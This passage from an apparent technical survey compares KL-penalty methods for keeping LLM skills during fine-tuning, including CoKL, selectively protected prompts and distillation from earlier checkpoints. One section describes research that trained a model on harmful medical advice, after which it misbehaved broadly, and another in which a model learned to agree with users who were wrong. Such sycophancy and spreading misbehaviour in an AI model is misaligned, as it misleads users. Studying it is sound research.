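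In the Qwen3 chat experiments, which used a learned reward, forward KL also preserved more of the model's mathematical ability than reverse KL, though its coefficient was 1,000 times as large. Forward KL had better retention in both comparisons, but neither isolates the effect of KL direction.

Forward KL can also slow learning. Yao and colleagues found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics. They suggest that forward KL keeps the policy more random than is useful for such problems. In RLHF for helpfulness, harmlessness and summarization, *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that forward KL gave steadier training but lower final scores. That experiment changed the direction of the KL between the trained policy and the policy that generated the samples, not the KL to the frozen reference, so it shows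 a cost of covering more responses but provides little evidence about old skills.

### Losing variety and losing a skill

A model can lose variety on a prompt without losing a skill. Suppose it used to prove a theorem in three ways and now always gives the same proof. It may still give one of the other proofs when a user asks for it by name, in which case only its default has changed. It has lost a skill if it can no longer produce that proof when asked.

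Success over many attempts can fall because the model has lost a skill or because its answers have become less varied. The change on Bird looks mostly like a loss of variety, because the model's usual answers became more accurate while its range of answers shrank. The fall in mathematics after SQL training looks more like a loss of skill, because nothing in the training rewarded one way of doing mathematics over another. But those mathematics scores all allow at least eight attempts, so a model that had only become more repetitive would also score lower. Single-attempt accuracy on the same problems would help distinguish these explanations.

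The argument about rare behaviours applies to responses that are rare on a particular prompt. Most skills are rare only on prompts that don't call for them. A chat model seldom writes French in reply to an English question, but it nearly always does when someone asks for a French translation. Even reverse KL would therefore heavily penalize a policy that stopped writing French on translation prompts.

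Suppose a model replies in French with probability 0.01 on chat prompts and 0.9 on translation prompts, and training divides the odds of a French reply by 148 on both. On translation prompts, the probability of a French reply falls from 90% to 6%. On chat prompts, reverse KL is 0.0096 nats and forward KL is 0.040, so switching to forward KL there would make the penalty about four times as large but still tiny. On translation prompts, reverse KL is 2.0 nats, about 200 times its value on chat prompts. For a skill like this one, adding prompts that call for it would strengthen the penalty far more than switching to forward KL.

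## Penalties that protect only correct answers or chosen tasks

The standard KL penalty ties a policy to the reference's mistakes as well as its skills, and it applies only to the prompts in the current run. Some researchers think a frozen reference is useful but the penalty covers the wrong things. In 2025 and 2026 they tried narrower penalties that compare the policy with the reference only on correct answers, or only on prompts for a skill the developer wants to keep.

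### Separating accuracy from the choice of correct answer

In August 2026, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* introduced Correctness-Conditioned KL (CoKL). The method needs a checker that can mark any response right or wrong. Let Z be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. Let π⁺ and π⁻ be its distributions over correct and wrong responses, each rescaled to sum to one. Forward KL then splits exactly into three terms:

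$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(Z_{\mathrm{ref}}\|Z)+Z_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^+)+(1-Z_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^-).$$

The term with Z compares two Bernoulli distributions, so it grows whenever the policy becomes more or less accurate than the reference. The term with π⁺ grows when the policy changes its preferences among correct answers, and the term with π⁻ grows when it changes its preferences among wrong answers.

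Suppose the reference policy sometimes answers a question correctly, with A or B, and sometimes wrongly, with C or D. Training produces two policies that both raise accuracy from 40% to 90%, but only one of them still gives B.

| | Reference | Policy that keeps B | Policy that nearly loses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (correct) | 0.30 | 0.675 | 0.89 |
| Probability of B (correct) | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.01 |
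| Probability of C (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of D (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy term, in nats | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correct-answer term | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Wrong-answer term | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Full forward KL | 0 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| CoKL | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

Full forward KL penalizes the policy that keeps B by 0.78 nats, almost all of it for becoming more accurate. CoKL keeps only KL(π⁺_ref‖π⁺), so its penalty for that policy is zero. The researchers drop the accuracy term because it works against training whenever the reference is often wrong, and the wrong-answer term because a developer has no reason to preserve the mistakes the reference makes most often.

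The gradient of CoKL is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^+_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^+}[\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

Gradient descent on this penalty raises the probability of the reference's correct answers and lowers the probability of the policy's own correct answers. The two effects cancel when the policy's distribution over correct answers matches the reference's. If each response has its own logit, the net push on a correct response y is π⁺_ref(y) − π⁺(y), and the push on every wrong response is zero. For the policy that nearly loses B, the push is 0.24 toward B and 0.24 away from A. Without the second average, the one over the policy's own correct answers, the penalty would be ordinary SFT on the reference's correct answers, which also raises accuracy.

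In practice, the researchers estimate both averages from samples. Before the new stage begins, the reference policy generates eight responses to each prompt in a set from an earlier task, and a checker marks each response as correct or incorrect. The researchers discard prompts with no correct response and store the rest, with their responses, in a buffer. During training, each update takes a few prompts from the buffer, and the current policy generates eight new responses to each. The loss compares the correct new responses with the correct stored ones.

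If all eight new responses are wrong, the policy's own average is missing, and the update for that prompt becomes SFT on the stored answers. This happens on about 0.4% of visits to a prompt the policy answers correctly half the time, and on 43% of visits when it answers correctly 10% of the time. The sampled penalty therefore pushes accuracy up mainly on prompts where it has fallen a long way.

### Whether a full penalty costs accuracy

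The theoretical case for CoKL is that a full KL penalty prevents even the best policy from always being right. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference is right with probability q. The optimal accuracies under reverse and forward KL are

$$Z_{\mathrm{reverse}}=\frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-q+q\,e^{1/\beta}},\qquad Z_{\mathrm{forward}}=\frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta q}}{2}.$$

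With CoKL, the optimal policy is always right at any β, and it keeps the reference's proportions among the correct answers.

| Reference's accuracy | β | Optimal accuracy, reverse KL | Optimal accuracy, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 23% | 32% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 99.96% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 0.01 | Almost 100% | 99.1% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | Almost 100% | 99.0% |

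Under reverse KL, the gap matters only if β is large or correct answers are very rare. At β = 0.05, a common value, the optimal policy is right at least half the time if the reference is right at least about once in 500 million attempts. A model that is right less often than that would almost never earn the reward. Forward KL lowers accuracy more at small β, by roughly β(1 − q), which is nine percentage points when β = 0.1 and the reference's accuracy q is 10%.

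The theorem also assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts, but in CoKL's language-model experiments, the reward applied to chat prompts and the penalty to mathematics prompts. With no reward on the mathematics prompts, a full penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference's accuracy, which is what a developer trying to preserve mathematical skill wants. The accuracy gap therefore can't explain the results of those experiments.

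### What conditioning on correctness adds

The researchers first tested CoKL in a setting that does match the theorem. A small network had to choose among 200 actions, 12 of them correct for each input, and started with about 10% of its probability on the correct ones. They compared penalties at settings that gave about 96% accuracy, averaging over five seeds. In 64 samples, the network trained with CoKL found more of the correct actions than networks trained with full forward or reverse KL.

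Accuracy doesn't explain CoKL's advantage, because the comparison held it roughly equal. The optimal policies under full forward and reverse KL also keep the reference's proportions among correct answers, so CoKL must have done better because of the path training took or the limits of the network.

The language-model tests extend the Qwen3 chat experiments described earlier, which used 50,000 mathematics problems and then about 7,500 chat prompts. The table adds CoKL and two "correct-only" penalties and gives the original scores. The mathematics score is the average accuracy on three tests, and the chat score is the reward model's average score on new prompts.

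| Penalty on mathematics prompts | 0.6B maths | 0.6B chat | 1.7B maths | 1.7B chat | 4B maths | 4B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| None | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Full reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Correct-only reverse KL | 24.8 | 63.0 | 36.3 | 38.5 | 56.8 | 43.1 |
| Full forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
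| Correct-only forward KL | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

All the penalties used mathematics prompts, so the table separates the effect of those prompts from the effect of conditioning on correctness. Compared with no penalty, full forward KL raised the three models' mathematics scores by about 32, 17 and 6 points. Switching from full forward KL to CoKL changed the scores by less than a point in every model. Almost all the retention therefore came from applying a forward penalty to mathematics prompts.

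Conditioning on correctness mainly helped the new task. CoKL's chat scores were higher than full forward KL's by 6.9 points in the smallest model, a substantial gain, but by only 1.5 and 1.2 points in the others. The researchers say that CoKL's advantage shrinks when there is less forgetting. Higher scores from a learned reward model could also reflect overoptimization. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol rate 240 responses without seeing the scores. When it rated one of two responses to the same prompt higher, the reward model also scored that response higher about 75% of the time.

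CoKL needs a checker for the mathematics prompts, and a developer who has one could instead use it to keep rewarding correct answers to those prompts during chat training. None of the five baselines did this, so the results don't show that mathematics prompts need a KL penalty.

It is also unclear why CoKL preserves accuracy. The exact penalty is zero even if a policy's accuracy falls from 80% to 10%, as long as the correct answers keep the same probabilities relative to one another. The researchers tried adding a loss for falling below the reference's accuracy, but it did not consistently improve retention and it lowered the chat scores. They conclude that forgetting happens more through shifts in probability among the correct answers than through a proportional drop in the probability of all of them.

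But the mathematics tests measure accuracy, and the smallest model's accuracy fell from 46% to 4% without a penalty. A more likely explanation is that the sampled penalty acts partly as SFT on the stored answers. The smallest, middle and largest models got all eight new responses wrong in 16%, 13% and 3% of groups, and each of those groups triggered plain SFT. When the researchers removed the stored answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter model's loss, it lost nearly as much mathematical skill as the model with no penalty.

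### Choosing which prompts to protect

In the SQL experiments described earlier, Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to questions that the original model usually answered correctly. In a further test with a Jensen–Shannon penalty, they varied how many of the model's eight attempts at a question had to be correct for the penalty to apply. In one run, they applied both the reward and the penalty to all 8,958 questions. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each trained model answered correctly in one attempt, or at least once in 16 attempts.

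| Questions under the penalty | Share of all questions | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, one attempt | Spider, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 0% | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Correct in all 8 attempts | 8% | 61.4 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 87.2 |
| Correct in at least 6 | 25% | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| Correct in at least 5 | 35% | 60.2 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 88.9 |
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

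Applying the penalty to every question preserved the most success over 16 attempts but gave the lowest single-attempt accuracy, below GRPO with no penalty. Applying it to only 8% of the questions improved both measures over GRPO. These results support a narrower penalty, although coverage may not fully explain them. Li and colleagues suggest that when the penalty covered every question, the model could satisfy both the reward and the penalty by copying the single stored answer to a question it had rarely solved.

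A penalty applied only to chosen prompts can also preserve skills on other tasks. Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to SQL questions, yet the model trained with the Jensen–Shannon version averaged 60.2% over repeated attempts in mathematics, almost the same as before training.

The CoKL results are less encouraging, because they show that even within mathematics, protecting one set of problems may not protect another. One of the three mathematics tests came from the same collection of problems as the buffer's prompts, and on that test CoKL prevented 83% of the loss in the 4-billion-parameter model. It prevented 44% of the loss on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and only 11% on the harder OlympiadBench, where accuracy fell from 57.6% to 41.0%. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model the figures were 88%, 87% and 51%, though the smallest model showed no such decline across the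 tests.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, studied the same issue in SFT, looking at behavior rather than skill. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, which tends to make a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. To confine the bad advice to medicine, they used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior. Applying a KL penalty on those examples gave a better trade-off between learning the medical advice and behaving well elsewhere than mixing them into the training data. It also beat more complicated methods, such as removing the part of each update that conflicted with the examples.

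One likely reason is that the model had not written the example answers. Ordinary training on them teaches the model those particular answers, whereas a KL penalty on the same text keeps the model close to its own earlier predictions, which contain much more information about how it used to behave. The comparison also helps explain why a KL penalty on the new task's responses worked so poorly in *Towards Continual Learning*, since that penalty covered none of the behavior at risk.

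The protection depended on how closely the examples matched the behavior they were meant to protect. In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, to find greatest common divisors. Every user in the training data who proposed an answer was right, so the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Examples of correcting users about capital cities did not stop it from endorsing wrong divisors. Only examples about divisors did, although the results varied a lot between runs.

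They then built a simpler test, in which the model had to name a color from a point's coordinates and a trigger word. They changed the rule for one category of trigger words, and accuracy on all other categories fell to zero. Mixing in examples with one trigger word from another category hardly helped the rest. Using five words from that category also improved accuracy on categories with no examples. This experiment used extra data without a KL penalty, but it suggests that a varied set of retention prompts will protect more than a narrow one.

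Some developers apply a similar idea after reinforcement learning. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model that Lambert lists as trained without a KL penalty, says that optimizing for one objective after another can gradually erode earlier capabilities. As a remedy, the final training stage uses checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers. The model answers prompts from a teacher's own reinforcement learning data, and each token's advantage is

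$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t|s_t)}{\pi(y_t|s_t)}.$$

This is the per-token update for reverse KL to the teacher, with no competing reward. Because the teacher supplies the advantage, one response per prompt is enough. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage".

The alternative is to rehearse old tasks during every stage. According to *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), this needs only the previous model and the old prompts, whereas recovery at the end needs a saved model from every stage. But each stage needs more rehearsal as the number of old tasks grows. With seven steps for each old task and 21 for each new one, the fifteenth stage would spend 98 steps on rehearsal. Over all 15 stages, rehearsal would take 735 steps and new tasks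 315. Neither the GLM-5 report nor the one on DeepSeek-V4, which uses a similar distillation stage, compares the two approaches, according to the paper.

### Weighting the penalty by token

Other proposals keep the same prompts but vary the penalty from token to token. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) multiplies the log-ratio at each token by a power of the reference's certainty, (H_max − H)/H_max, where H is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution and H_max is the maximum possible entropy.

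Suppose the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and the power is 10. The penalty keeps about 99% of its strength when the reference gives one token nearly all the probability, and about 12% when ten tokens are equally likely. The policy can therefore explore where the reference is uncertain while staying close to the reference where it is confident. In reinforcement learning on addition, this method beat the standard penalty. The result is evidence that the method improves learning, but it doesn't show that the model retains more of its earlier skills. The method also doesn't help when the reference is confident and wrong.

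Researchers disagree about which tokens need the penalty most. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) makes it strictest on the tokens that matter most to the reward, because exploiting those would raise the reward most. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026), a method for SFT, leaves tokens with high entropy and high KL out of the training loss. Predictions for these tokens still drifted as training on the other tokens changed the shared weights, so the method adds a KL penalty on the omitted tokens to limit the drift.

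### Skills that no program can check

CoKL needs a checker only for the skill it protects, so it can protect mathematics or coding during ordinary RLHF. Translation, summarization and tone are harder to protect, because no program can reliably divide the answers into right and wrong. The CoKL paper suggests treating any response that scores above a chosen threshold as correct. But if the score comes from a reward model, the penalty will also preserve bad answers that the reward model scores above the threshold, and the result will depend on where the developer sets it.

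Full KL on retention prompts avoids this problem because it doesn't require checking which answers are right. A developer could apply it to translation prompts, but it would also preserve the reference policy's bad translations. In the CoKL experiments, full forward KL retained about as much mathematics as CoKL, so working without a checker may reduce retention very little.

Both methods still require extra sampling and scoring. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the first training step took 205 seconds with no penalty, 310 with full forward KL and 323 with CoKL, so CoKL made the step 58% longer. Much of the extra time went on the mathematics responses, which are longer than chat responses. Protecting many skills would require either more prompts per update or fewer prompts for each skill.

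*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with a constraint that acts only on faulty responses. The reference model rewrites each of the policy's responses with as few changes as possible. If the new version earns a higher reward, the policy also trains to reproduce it. The reward can come from a learned reward model, so the method works for dialogue as well as code.

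Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained with PPO on both kinds of task. With the rewriting method, reward and KL from the reference both kept rising. With a standard KL penalty, KL levelled off early, and with no constraint the policy eventually collapsed. In a separate comparison with DAPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model averaged 33.0% on four coding benchmarks with rewriting and 29.3% without it, but training with rewriting took 48% longer.

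The PPO comparison may favor rewriting. Ma and colleagues deliberately raised the learning rate until PPO with a standard KL penalty began to collapse, then adjusted the penalty until training stabilized. They tested the models only on dialogue and coding, the tasks used for training, so the experiments don't show whether a policy that moves so far from its reference keeps its other skills.
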